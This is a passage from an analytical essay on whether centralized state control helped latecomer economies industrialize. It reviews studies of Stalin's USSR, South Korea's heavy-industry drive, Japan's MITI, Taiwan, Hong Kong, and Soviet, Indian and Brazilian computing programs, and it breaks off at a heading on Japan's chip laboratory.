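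One is investment, the share of machinery and construction output that went back into the industries that produced it, which rose from about 7% in the 1920s to 23% by the mid-1930s. Another is how factories hired. Under a "hard budget", a factory hires workers only while each adds at least as much value as their wage, as a private firm would. Under a "soft budget", it must meet an output target and bank credit covers its losses, so it hires far more people. The last is farming. Under the New Economic Policy (NEP) of the 1920s, peasants sold their grain freely while the state kept the banks and large factories. Collectivization replaced this with compulsory deliveries at low prices.

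The table starts with the economy least like Stalin's and adds his policies one at a time. The capital figures come from another of Allen's papers, *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001). All amounts are in billions of 1937 rubles.

| Policies | GDP in 1939 | Capital outside agriculture in 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s investment pattern, hard budgets, free farm markets | 240.6 | 162.9 |
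| With investment in heavy industry | 290.3 | 258.7 |
| With soft budgets as well | 348.3 | 318.0 |
| With collectivized farms as well | 364.6 | 343.9 |
| Actual result in 1939 | 344.9 | 344.7 |
| Actual starting point in 1928 | 200.9 | 136.3 |

In Allen's simulations, investment in heavy industry adds 21% to GDP and soft budgets add another 20%, but collectivization adds only 5%. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the complete simulation overshoots actual 1939 GDP by almost 6% and the version without collectivization comes closer. Allen concludes that Stalin was not necessary, although he thinks planning and state-owned industry were very effective.

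Soft budgets helped because the villages had more people than the farms could use. Suppose a peasant adds nothing to the harvest but could produce 60 rubles' worth of goods in a factory that pays 100. A private owner would lose 40 rubles by hiring this person, yet the country would gain 60 rubles of output. The gain disappears once the worker could produce more elsewhere.

Allen's comparison is somewhat unfair to capitalism. His hard-budget economy leaves the surplus workers unemployed, with no government public works or wage subsidies. He also doesn't simulate private factories that receive cheap state credit for hiring or for heavy investment. His results therefore suggest that directing investment and creating jobs helped, but they can't show that the state had to own the factories to do either.

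Allen may also overestimate how well the NEP would have worked. His simulation assumes that farm output would have kept growing without collectivization, and would have been 16% higher in 1939. Stalin's government turned to force because peasants were not selling enough grain to feed the cities. If they had kept holding it back, industry would have grown more slowly than Allen estimates, though higher grain prices might have persuaded them to sell.

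### Were monopolies the obstacle?

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, start from the tsarist economy and ask why so few peasants had left farming for industry. They use a standard growth model with two sectors, agriculture and everything else, and measure how far the real economy was from one with free competition. They call the gap for workers the labor wedge and split it into three parts:

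labor wedge = consumption component × production component × mobility component

The consumption component compares how people value food and manufactured goods with the prices they pay. The production component compares what workers add to output with what they earn, in industry relative to farming. The mobility component is the ratio of industrial to farm wages. With perfect competition, all three equal 1.

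Between 1885 and 1913 the labor wedge averaged 11.5, as if the government had put a 1,050% tax on moving a worker from a farm to a factory. The mobility component averaged only 1.85, which is evidence against Gerschenkron's view that the village commune, which made it costly for peasants to leave, was a major obstacle to industry. The production component was much larger. Factory workers added about three times as much to output as they earned, as one would expect if monopolies were limiting production to keep prices high.

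A rough check gives a similar answer. In 1913 Russian factories added 3 billion rubles to national output and employed 2.3 million people at an average of 257 rubles a year. Wages were therefore about 20% of that amount, while 60% to 70% is normal in such models. Monopoly is a plausible explanation, since cartels dominated iron, steel and oil, and founding a joint-stock company required the tsar's permission, but the low wage share alone doesn't establish the cause. The version published in 2017 names barriers to new firms as well as monopoly.

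Under Stalin, the production component fell almost to 1 by 1935. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that this fall alone accounts for nearly all of the movement out of agriculture between 1928 and 1939, and for 4.2 of the 4.4 percentage points of annual growth in GDP per head. Soviet managers had to meet output targets instead of maximizing profits, so they hired workers that a monopolist would have turned away. Falling efficiency in industry reduced growth by 2.9 points a year, but other changes largely offset this loss.

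The economists then simulated a Russia that removed the monopolies and kept its tsarist rate of productivity growth. Its GDP in 1940 was 50% higher than with the monopolies in place, and its manufacturing output was at least a third above the Soviet level.

The two models lead to different conclusions, but in both, Russian industry would have employed too few people if left alone, and Soviet targets corrected this. Allen attributes the problem to surplus labor, which private firms had no reason to hire. Cheremukhin and his colleagues attribute it to monopoly. If they are right, letting new firms compete could have solved the problem without the efficiency lost under central control.

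But their alternative needs a government willing to do that. The tsars distrusted independent businesses, and many industrialists lived on tariffs and state orders that they would have fought to keep. The simulation also holds exports at their 1913 level. Allen calculates that more than half of Russia's prewar growth came from farming and from transporting and selling grain, helped by rising wheat prices. Those prices collapsed between the wars, and wheat exporters such as Argentina and Australia did badly.

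### Which Russia is the right comparison?

Stalin's economic record looks much better if the comparison with tsarist growth starts in 1928 rather than 1913. GDP per head grew by 1.91% a year between 1885 and 1913, and at that rate it would have been 67% higher in 1940 than in 1913. It actually rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940, but because the 1928 level was close to that of 1913, this left it only slightly above the tsarist trend. Starting from 1928, the tsarist rate would have produced a rise of just 25% by 1940.

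Both starting points are a little unfair. A comparison from 1913 assumes that Russia would otherwise have avoided the First World War as well as the revolution, while one from 1928 doesn't count the civil war against the Bolsheviks. Russia also had so little capital in 1928 that it would have grown somewhat under almost any policy, by an estimated 1.2% a year according to Cheremukhin and colleagues.

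Soviet growth also looks faster when measured in 1913 prices, because machinery was scarce and expensive then, so each additional machine adds a lot to measured output. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the same Gerschenkron.

In 2013 an earlier version of the Cheremukhin study also compared the Soviet Union with Japan, which had been about as poor and agricultural as Russia before the First World War. Stalin's policies compared badly with both Japan's path and the tsarist one, and the economists' answer to whether he was necessary was a "definite no." Japan seems a reasonable comparison, since Bairoch's index shows Russia and Japan with the same industrial output per person in 1913.

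Allen agrees that Japan did better, but thinks hardly any other country could have matched Japan. Among the economies that were poor in 1928, he ranks the Soviet Union second only to Japan in growth up to 1970. He thinks that without the revolution, Russia would have resembled Latin America or India, because the tsars never attempted reforms on the scale of Japan's. This is a fair warning against assuming the best possible alternative for Russia. But Japan caught up faster without Soviet planning, which is enough to refute the claim that latecomers in general needed it.

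Defenders of Stalin also argue that his industry saved the country from Hitler. Soviet factories built far more tanks than Germany's in 1942 and 1943, and a richer economy that made more cloth and fewer tanks might have lost. Neither model tests this argument. If it is right, it supports state orders for weapons and the factories to make them. It gives much less support to collectivization, which led to the deaths of millions of people and the loss of a large part of the country's livestock.

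### The famine

Stalin's campaign against the kulaks, the more prosperous peasants, affected five or six million people, many of whom the state exiled or killed. Other peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over to the collective farms. Harvests fell, but the state went on taking grain, and from 1933 internal passports kept hungry villagers out of the cities. The historians Davies, Harrison and Wheatcroft estimated that there may have been up to 8.5 million excess deaths between 1927 and 1936, most of them in the famine of 1933.

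The country had enough food to prevent this. Allen estimates that 2,022 calories per person per day were available in 1932, almost the same as the 2,030 in 1929, when there was no famine. Cheremukhin and colleagues find that farm output per head stayed above its late nineteenth-century level throughout the crisis. Both blame the way the state collected and distributed food.

Any assessment of central control should therefore include the famine. A private grain trade can also let people starve, but no merchant could have seized the grain of an entire region and closed the roads out. China's centrally planned economy had a similar famine from 1959 to 1961. The economists Meng, Qian and Yared attributed most of those deaths to poor information within the government, which is an example of Hayek's knowledge problem. Ignorance explains at most part of the Soviet famine, since Stalin's government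 knew enough about the hunger to stop people from fleeing it.

### Why growth stopped

The Soviet economy recovered quickly after the Second World War, then slowed for two decades. Allen gives these average annual growth rates, in percent:

| Period | Total output | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
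| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

The Soviet government was still adding capital at more than 6% a year in the 1980s but getting very little extra output from it. Many specialists blame a failure to innovate. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they avoided installing new processes, which meant stopping production for a while. The main maker of Soviet oil-field equipment even used its research facilities to produce more drilling rigs.

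Allen objects that these incentives were just as bad in the 1950s, when productivity was rising. That is a good point, but in the growth models of Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, weak incentives to innovate reduce a country's growth more as it catches up. By 1970 Soviet GDP per head was a little over a third of the American level, not far past the point where Zilibotti found that many developing countries slow down.

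The economist Martin Weitzman offered an explanation that doesn't depend on a drop in productivity. He estimated that Soviet industry could not easily replace workers with machines. In an extreme case, where every machine needs one operator, a country with 100 workers and 60 machines gains from each new machine until it has 100, and gains nothing from any more. The Soviet Union had put its surplus farm workers to work by about the 1960s, so on this account the strategy of the 1930s stopped working.

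Allen mostly blames the slowdown on the leaders, who wasted enormous sums on bad investments once surplus labor was gone and diverted research to the military. He still regards the earlier growth as a success for planning, but concedes that it created "the need for someone to plan centrally." When the planners chose badly, the mistake affected the whole economy. Private firms might have tried something else, but they remained largely illegal until the late 1980s.

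## East Asia after 1950: statistical studies of state-directed industry

South Korea's government also chose industries for the whole country in the 1970s, but it left most factories in private hands and expected them to export. Japan had done much the same since the 1950s, and Taiwan had its own version. All three came much closer to American incomes than the Soviet Union ever did, and many scholars credited a strong state that guided private business. East Asia is therefore the best case for central control in a latecomer, and economists have tested it with better statistics than they have for Meiji Japan or tsarist Russia.

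### How a developmental state works

A developmental state steers private firms toward industrial goals and ties its support to their performance. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the idea famous in a 1982 book about Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). MITI's officials won their posts in competitive examinations, and politicians mostly didn't interfere with their work. The officials picked industries for Japan to develop, then used cheap loans, tax breaks and permits for foreign technology to persuade companies to enter them.

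In 1989 the economist Alice Amsden described how South Korea attached conditions to its support for firms. Those that received cheap credit had to meet targets, usually for exports, and could lose the credit if they missed them. When Shinjin, once the country's largest carmaker, failed in the 1970s, its state-controlled creditors eventually transferred its share of the business to Daewoo. Robert Wade, who studied Taiwan, emphasized how its government steered investment into chosen industries while exposing many firms to foreign competition.

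Peter Evans asked in 1995 why similar policies in other countries had often enriched officials and their friends. He thought officials needed close ties to business to know what firms could do, but enough independence to refuse them favors.

In such a system the state decides who gets credit but seldom owns the borrowers. Several firms usually compete in each industry, so one bad manager cannot ruin the whole industry, and a firm can still try to succeed without the ministry's support. Honda began making cars in 1963, while MITI was trying to keep newcomers out of the industry, and it could not have done so under a state monopoly.

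Exports also gave officials information that Soviet planners lacked. A factory manager can mislead a ministry about costs, but a buyer in Los Angeles can compare the product with others and will buy a competitor's if it is better. A government that lent chips to AI companies could apply the same test by renewing loans only for companies that won paying customers abroad.

The Korean system was still highly centralized in its control of credit. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) reports that the government nationalized the commercial banks in 1961 and kept controlling stakes of 35% to 60% during the 1970s. Firms also needed its permission to borrow abroad, so a company that displeased the government had almost no other source of large loans. When Kukje, one of the biggest conglomerates, lost its credit and collapsed in 1985, many Koreans suspected that this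 was because its chairman had given too little money to causes the president favored.

### South Korea's drive into heavy industry

Before 1973, South Korea offered exporters at least 38 incentives, on roughly equal terms whatever they made. In January 1973, the government began to favor six sectors: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

Lane (2025) explains in *Manufacturing Revolutions* that South Korea promoted heavy industry mainly for military reasons. In 1969 President Nixon told America's Asian allies to provide for their own defense, and about a third of the American soldiers in South Korea left soon afterwards. North Korea had built up its arms industry during the 1960s. The South's early attempts to make weapons had failed, partly because its factories could not supply good enough materials.

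Foreign lenders had thought heavy industry was a mistake for Korea. The World Bank helped block a steel mill in 1969 because Korea had "no comparative advantage in the production of steel," meaning that its workers and capital would produce more in other industries. Korean planners answered that investment could create such an advantage. They borrowed parts of their program from a 1958 to 1968 plan by Japan, a neighbor that had recently succeeded. President Park Chung-hee pushed the program through after seizing dictatorial powers in late 1972.

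The government's most important tool was the policy loan. These subsidized loans made up half of all domestic credit, carried interest rates about 5 percentage points below those of ordinary loans and gave borrowers longer to repay. The advantage was often larger, because many firms could not get an ordinary bank loan and had to borrow on an unofficial market at 30% to 40% a year. The favored industries also paid less tax on their investments and little or no duty on many imported machines and materials. On average they had less protection from imports than other industries, and their tariffs were not especially high.

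### What Lane's comparison found

Lane compared targeted manufacturing industries with untargeted ones, before and after the drive began. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the equation is

ln(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + τₜ + βₜ × Targetedᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the output of industry i in year t. The term αᵢ captures lasting differences between industries, such as shipyards being larger than bakeries, and τₜ captures anything that affected all industries equally in a given year. Targetedᵢ is 1 for industries in the drive and 0 for the rest, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient βₜ measures how the gap in output between targeted and other industries in year t differed from the gap in 1972.

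This comparison measures the effect of the drive only if the two groups would have kept growing at similar rates without it. Their similar growth from 1967 to 1972 gives some support for that assumption, but six years is a short record.

The table gives the average change in targeted industries after 1973, relative to untargeted ones. One set of estimates uses 278 narrowly defined industries from 1970 to 1986, and the other uses 88 broader ones from 1967 to 1986.

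| Outcome | Narrow industries | Broad industries |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Employment | +64% | +31% |
| Output per worker | +17% | +17% |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |
| Investment | +81% | +25% |

The estimated effect on output is large but imprecise. For the narrow industries, the range of uncertainty runs from roughly 64% to 227%. For the broader industries, the gains in employment and investment could be due to chance. The fall in relative prices is good evidence that the drive did more than create protected monopolies, which would normally have charged more.

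Exports took longer to respond. Lane used an index that is above 1 when a product makes up a larger share of Korea's exports than of the world's. Before 1973, the targeted industries averaged 0.4 and the others 1.27. The drive raised a targeted product's chance of scoring above 1 by about 11 percentage points, and much of that gain came after 1979. South Korea was also 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to score above 1 in these products than countries at a similar level of development, so a worldwide shift of heavy industry to poorer countries does not fully explain the change.

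Firms that bought from the targeted industries gained too. An untargeted industry had about 4.4% higher output after 1973 for each additional percentage point of its inputs that came from targeted industries. Its prices also tended to fall, though the decline had begun before the drive. Suppliers to the targeted industries gained little, perhaps because planners had chosen industries near the start of the production chain.

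The drive ended when an assassin killed Park in 1979. The new government cut back the special loans and tax breaks, but the targeted industries kept most of their lead until at least 1986, when Lane's data end. This persistence matters because a subsidy can make an industry bigger while the money lasts. Lane thinks workers and managers learned by doing. Costs fell faster with experience in the targeted industries, but Lane treats this evidence as only suggestive.

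### What the comparison cannot show

Lane's method measures how far the favored industries pulled ahead of others, not how much the country gained. Suppose two industries each produced 100 in 1972, and by 1980 the favored one produces 300 and the other 130. The favored industry's output is then 131% higher than the other's. If both would have reached 130 without the drive, the country gained 170 in total output. If both would have reached 220, because capital and engineers would have gone where they were more useful, the country lost 10.

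Untargeted industries kept growing, and their investment did not fall, which makes the second possibility less likely. But they could still have grown more slowly than they would have without the drive. In VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the study, Lane acknowledged that it included very little about the program's "tremendous costs."

The study also cannot show whether the drive needed a dictator. Park ruled over textile mills as well as shipyards, so τₜ absorbs any effect his rule had on all industries equally. Answering that question would require a South Korea that ran the same program under an elected government. Similarly, the study provides little evidence about ownership, because private firms dominated both groups.

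The planners may also have picked industries that were about to grow quickly anyway, in which case the method would credit the drive with growth that would have happened without it. The lenders' pessimism is evidence against this, but lenders can be wrong, and Japan had recently succeeded in the same industries, which suggests that the planners had some reason to expect growth.

### Better plants in the wrong proportions

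Output per worker can rise simply because each worker has more machines. Total factor productivity, or TFP, corrects for this by measuring how much a plant or industry produces from its labor and capital together. On that measure the drive looks less successful. Kim, Lee and Shin, in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, found that TFP rose faster at plants in the targeted industries and regions than at plants elsewhere, but that TFP for those industries and regions as a whole rose no faster than in the rest of the country.

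This can happen when less productive plants expand. Suppose one plant makes 3 units per machine, another makes 2, and each has 5 machines, for an average of 2.5. Both become 10% more productive, but the government helps the weaker plant buy 10 more machines. Together they now make 49.5 units from 20 machines, an average of 2.475, slightly less than before.

NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021) reports that without such misallocation, total factor productivity (TFP) in the targeted industries and regions would have been 40% higher in 1980. One possible cause is that the chaebol, the family conglomerates, received more support than their plants deserved. Lane's estimates show TFP in the targeted industries rising slightly, with a clear difference only after 1979, so the two studies disagree somewhat. Both suggest that the drive did much more to expand industries than to make them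 efficient.

### The effects thirty years later

Choi and Levchenko followed individual firms for much longer. They collected the contracts for 369 foreign loans that the South Korean government approved for manufacturers between 1973 and 1979. The state guaranteed these loans, so borrowers paid only about 1% a year after inflation. The loans were worth 17% of the country's 1972 GDP, but only about 9% of the firms in the data received one.

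Officials may have chosen firms that would have grown anyway. To address this, Choi and Levchenko relied on the drive having favored nine southeastern regions as well as certain industries. They measured how much faster heavy industry grew than other industries in those regions, then compared that gap with the gap elsewhere. The government never fully explained why it chose these regions, but they were far from the North Korean border and home to many of Park's supporters. Neither fact should have made heavy industry in particular grow faster there decades later.

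The economists estimate that doubling a firm's subsidized credit raised its sales growth between 1982 and 2009 by 8.3 percentage points in total, or about 0.3 points a year. Once they allow for effects spreading between neighboring firms, the combination of region and industry only weakly predicts which firms got loans. The long-run effect remained when they used tests designed for weak predictors.

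They then built a model in which firms learn by producing but cannot borrow enough to produce as much as they should. The strength of learning comes from comparing the two effects of credit:

ξ = (1/σ) × (long-run effect on sales / short-run effect on sales)

The ratio of the effects is 1.43, and σ, which measures how readily customers switch between firms, is 3. These values give a ξ of about 0.48, so a firm that produces 10% more in the first period is nearly 5% more productive in the second.

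In this model, South Korean welfare would have been 3.9% lower without the subsidized loans if the benefits of the learning lasted forever, and 2.6% lower if they lasted only a decade. When Choi and Levchenko allowed for statistical error, the gain ranged from zero to 8%. The drive therefore probably helped, even after counting the subsidies as a cost to taxpayers.

Such a gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that the drive was necessary. VoxDev's *The role of large firms in South Korea's growth miracle* (2026) reports that GDP per head rose nearly twelvefold between 1972 and 2011. The model measures welfare rather than GDP per head, and the calculation leaves out domestic policy loans and tax breaks. But even a 20% gain would be a small part of a twelvefold increase.

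### Japan's support for slow industries

Beason and Weinstein's *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993; published in a journal in 1996) found that a disproportionate share of government support went to slow-growing sectors and to sectors where larger size did not lower costs. If MITI had picked winners, the industries it helped most should have grown fastest. The study also found no evidence that the support raised productivity.

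The earlier study measured how much better the government treated each sector than the average one, because a cheap loan moves workers and capital into an industry only if other industries do not get the same terms. According to Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, support did attract workers and capital, but much of the support went to politically influential sectors. Pinkovskiy repeated the exercise for the 1990s and found no reliable link between support and growth in that decade either.

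These results are considerable evidence against the view that MITI was a far-sighted planner, but weaker evidence that its help was useless. If a government rescues failing industries such as coal mining, support will be correlated with slow growth even if it does some good. Officials may also have goals other than growth. In the 1990s, Japan's state development bank supplied most of the loans to electricity, gas and water companies, presumably to keep those services running. Lane's study is less open to this problem because it follows the same industries before and after a sudden change in policy.

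### The critics and the newer studies

Anne Krueger, a former chief economist of the World Bank, credited East Asia's growth mainly to open trade and sensible economic management. Her earlier work with Baran Tuncer on Turkey had found that protected industries did not cut their costs faster than others. Howard Pack argued that the industries Japan and South Korea targeted had few links to the rest of the economy, so helping them would have done little for other industries. Lane's results for downstream firms fairly directly counter Pack's argument, at least for South Korea. They do not rule out Krueger's explanation, because South Korean firms also had to compete in export markets, and nobody has completely separated the effects of that competition from those of state support.

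In 2024 Réka Juhász, Lane and Dani Rodrik surveyed the newer research and found it more favorable to industrial policy than the older studies, many of which had only looked for correlations. In one of the newer studies, Juhász found that French regions cut off from British yarn by Napoleon's wars built up more mechanized cotton spinning and kept it after the wars. But Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur found that China's shipbuilding subsidies won a large share of the world market but earned the country rather little.

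The newer studies show a policy's effects better, but each covers a particular place and time. They also tend to examine policies that governments carried out, so they reveal little about countries where officials announced a plan but spent the money on something else.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong

South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong grew rich quickly with very different amounts of state direction. The growth figures in the table come from the economic historian Angus Maddison.

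| | South Korea | Taiwan | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the main banks in the 1970s | State | State | Private |
| State role in heavy industry | Cheap loans to conglomerates, and a state steel company | State companies in steel, oil refining and basic petrochemicals | Very small |
| Typical exporter | Conglomerate | Small or medium-sized firm | Small or medium-sized firm |
| GDP per head in 1990 as a multiple of 1950 | About 10 | About 11 | About 8 |

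Hong Kong's multiple is lower partly because it started more than twice as rich as the others, and it was still well ahead of them in 1990.

South Korea concentrated its support on a few business groups. The three largest firms in each manufacturing sector had about 10% of the sector's sales in 1972 and nearly 29% in 2011. In the VoxDev article, Choi, Levchenko and two other economists argue that productivity made these firms big in the long run, since most of their special treatment had disappeared by the 1990s. Without the firms' unusual success, GDP per head in 2011 would have been about 21% lower, and Samsung Electronics alone accounts for a third of that difference. But Choi and Levchenko's work also suggests that early loans helped firms become productive, so the effects of productivity and subsidies are hard to separate.

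Taiwan's government owned more of industry than South Korea's did, especially in the 1950s, but it did less to help private exporters grow large. Thousands of family firms made shoes, bicycles and electronic parts, often with money from relatives or unofficial lenders. Lane's *Online Appendix for Manufacturing Revolutions* cites a 1993 study in which Yang argued that Taiwan's investment subsidies did not increase investment. Taiwan later became the world's leading chip manufacturer, with considerable help from the state.

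Hong Kong had free trade, private banks and hardly any industrial subsidies. But its government owned nearly all the land and by the 1980s housed over 40% of the population. Hong Kong also had advantages that few latecomers have. It was a port city under British rule, and textile manufacturers who fled Shanghai around 1949 brought money and skills.

The comparison rules out the idea that fast growth required one particular degree of centralization, but it doesn't show that the degree made no difference. All three economies sold heavily to the United States and educated their people well, and South Korea and Taiwan also carried out land reform and received substantial American aid. With only three cases, any of these factors could explain more of the growth than industrial policy does.

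Hong Kong is also a poor counterexample for heavy industry, because it never had much. South Korea and Taiwan did, and in both the first large modern steel mill was state-owned, as Japan's had been in 1901. This fits Gerschenkron's theory about large investments. But American and German steelmakers had managed without state ownership, and private conglomerates built South Korea's large shipyards with the help of state loans.

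### Whether other countries can copy them

The World Bank's 1993 book on East Asia credited the region's growth to sound economic management, schooling and a push for exports. It rejected the idea that industrial policy was central to that growth and warned countries without strong institutions against trying it, according to *The World Bank's East Asian Miracle*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development. Fulcrum's *World Bank Resurrects Industrial Policy* reports that the Bank reversed this advice in 2026 and now recommends industrial policy as an option for every country.

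The old warning still partly applies. Lane thinks that successful industrial policy probably depends on capable officials and on leaders with a political reason to make it work, and wrote in 2017 that few low-income countries could run such a program. South Korea's leaders feared invasion, which gave them a strong reason to care about the quality of the steel. Even these leaders did not plan to end the drive on time, as they should have under the economic models. It stopped only when Park died, and in 1981 the central bank had to set up a fund to rescue some of the favored firms.

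Governments with less capable officials tend to target more industries, though they might do better with fewer. The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* reviewed the national plans of 183 economies and found that low-income ones target 13 industries on average, more than twice as many as rich ones.

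## Latecomer programs in computing and electronics

Computers resemble AI more closely than steel or ships do. They were used across the whole economy, the frontier moved every few years, and almost every country had to catch up with American companies. Between 1960 and 1990, governments tried approaches ranging from state ownership to a shared laboratory for private rivals. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, concludes from this period that central coordination helps a country catch up with existing techniques but fails at the frontier, where nobody knows which technique will win.

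### The Soviet Union copies IBM

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union made many kinds of computer that could not run one another's programs. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) show from declassified archives in *How IBM Won* that by 1967 the leadership accepted that its earlier measures had failed and that the gap with advanced countries was growing. The leadership decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of large and small machines that all ran the same software. The government ignored other options that leading Soviet scientists had proposed. Bodrova and Kalinov blame this partly on ministries that put their own interests first, and partly on leaders who did not see how important computers would become.

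The Soviet state owned every factory but still took years to settle its plans for a computer project. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan about ten years earlier, while the official history dated the decision to December 1969. According to the CIA, the Soviet Union announced the project in 1967 and brought in five Eastern European countries in 1969. IBM had launched the System/360 in 1964 and began replacing it in 1970.

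*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) judged the copies backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable economic importance. *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, defends the decision to copy and stresses that it gave the country common standards for tapes, disks and data codes. A central authority can impose such standards quickly, and they are useful even on mediocre machines. But the shared design also made the mediocrity easier to see. The museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* reports that when Poland built a better model than the Soviet factories had, fierce arguments broke out in Moscow, because the architecture was the same and only the quality of the components could explain the difference.

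Hitachi and Fujitsu also chose IBM-compatible designs at about this time and became major computer makers, so copying IBM was not itself the mistake. Unlike Soviet engineers, the two companies could buy American equipment, and they competed with each other for customers who had a choice. The American embargo and the planned economy both held Soviet engineers back, so their record can't show how much harm either did alone.

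### Zelenograd and the network nobody built

The Soviet government also built a town for chipmaking, Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. In *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, Malashevich and Malashevich describe how Alexander Shokin, the head of the state electronics committee, won over Nikita Khrushchev. In May 1962, Shokin arranged for Khrushchev to see a tiny radio and a compact computer at a Leningrad design bureau, after a rehearsal the day before. The decree creating the center followed in August, and by 1971 the center employed 12,800 people.

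Frey treats Zelenograd as a failure of central control. In Silicon Valley, engineers moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once, while Moscow officials directed everything in Zelenograd. Malashevich and Malashevich, however, report that Zelenograd trailed the world's best chips by only zero to three years from 1964 to 1980. Angstrem, one of its plants, made a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1975, a year after Intel, and a 64-kilobit chip in 1979, at about the same time as Intel.

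They date the decline to about 1980 and blame a shortage of money for mass production. The experimental plants had to fill orders that ordinary factories could not, so they had little capacity to try new materials and processes. One of the two comes from Angstrem, so some pride is likely. The date of a first chip also doesn't show how many good ones a plant could make or at what cost. If they are roughly right, though, planners could reproduce a known chip but did not pay for enough factories. That is still a failure of central allocation, but it differs from the lack of experiment that Frey describes.

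The national computer network, OGAS, failed for almost the opposite reason. Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, wanted to link computers across the country to give planners the up-to-date figures that Hayek thought they could never collect. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* dates the project from 1962 to 1970, when the state refused to fund it. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, the ministries, the statistical administration and the State Planning Committee all opposed it, the last two because they feared losing influence.

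Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, blames the failure on unregulated competition among Soviet institutions. He contrasts it with the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the US Defense Department funded and university researchers built together. Peters later wrote that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." The Times Higher Education review of his book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts more weight on the network's rigid, top-down design. Both explanations may be right, but the design was never tested. The Soviet state owned the institutions involved and still could not make them cooperate, so formal central ownership is a poor guide to how much coordination a country will get.

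### India's state computer maker

For much of the 1970s, India relied heavily on one state company, the Electronics Corporation of India Limited (ECIL), which the Department of Atomic Energy had set up in 1967. The government protected it by withholding licenses from private firms that wanted to make minicomputers. ECIL designed and built India's first commercial minicomputers, but they were expensive and soon out of date. IBM left the country in 1978 rather than give up majority ownership of its Indian business. At about the same time, the government began to license private manufacturers, including HCL and DCM, and they overtook ECIL within a few years.

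The private firms had good timing, because cheap imported microprocessors had just made small computers much easier to build. ECIL had developed its early machines without them. India's limits on imported parts also raised costs for everyone. Still, under a monopoly the whole country would have had to wait for ECIL to make good use of the new chips, whereas several firms could try at once.

Peter Evans, who compared computing in India, Brazil and South Korea, thought governments did better at drawing private firms into a new industry than at making computers. Brazil drew private firms in, but its customers paid high prices as a result.

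### Brazil's reserved market

In 1977, Brazil's military government began reserving the small-computer market for domestic companies. Foreign firms could still make mainframes there but not microcomputers. The state controlled imports and market entry, while Brazilian firms decided what to make. By the 1980s, ten of these firms accounted for about 80% of legal microcomputer sales, mostly of copies of Apple and IBM machines.

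Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, compared these computers with American ones. They collected 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian models from lists that a São Paulo newspaper published between 1984 and 1992. Because a 1990 computer was much better than a 1984 one, they used a hedonic equation, which separates the price of a machine's features from other changes in price. In simplified form, it is

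ln(price) = constant + value of features + effect of model's age + effect of quarter

The features include memory, disk size and processor type. The last term measures how much the price of the same computer fell from one quarter to the next.

Brazilian computers improved fast but stayed well behind American ones. In 1985, a buyer in Brazil got what an American could have bought for the same money in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag was more than five years. Luzio and Greenstein conclude that Brazilians paid 70% to 100% more for a similar model. Their estimates for single years vary more, implying a difference of 87% in 1984 but only 18% in 1987 and 27% in 1988. The government froze the exchange rate for part of this period, which makes any comparison in dollars rough, so the lag in years is probably more reliable.

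They also estimated what the policy cost buyers:

loss = sales × k × (1 + εk/2)

Here k is the fraction by which free imports would have cut the price, and ε, which they set at 1.5, measures how strongly demand responds to price. In 1984 legal sales were $126.5 million and k was 0.466, so buyers lost about $80 million. Buyers' losses from 1984 to 1988 totaled $716 million, or 33% of what they spent. In the published version of the study, Luzio and Greenstein (1995) lowered the estimate to nearly 20% of spending. Brazilian producers gained some of that money, so the country as a whole lost less than its computer buyers did.

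Part of the trouble was that the law required computer makers to buy Brazilian components, which cost two to five times the international price. The firms did not export, so unlike South Korean manufacturers, they never had to satisfy foreign customers. Big companies and public agencies had to buy legally because inspectors could easily raid them, but individuals mostly bought smuggled machines. By one estimate, smugglers had 65% of the market in 1991.

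When Fernando Collor became president in 1990 and promised to end the protection, firms cut prices and dropped their worst products. Adjusted for inflation and quality, prices had been falling by 6.6% a quarter and then fell by 9.4% a quarter.

The policy achieved some of its supporters' aims. Beck's *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* credits Brazilian officials with persuading local banks and industrial groups to invest, building technical skills, and limiting the power of foreign computer companies for more than a decade. But the computer industry itself did not retain those skills well. After 1990 many of the engineers lost their jobs, and others ended up selling products for joint ventures with multinationals.

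### Japan's joint chip laboratory

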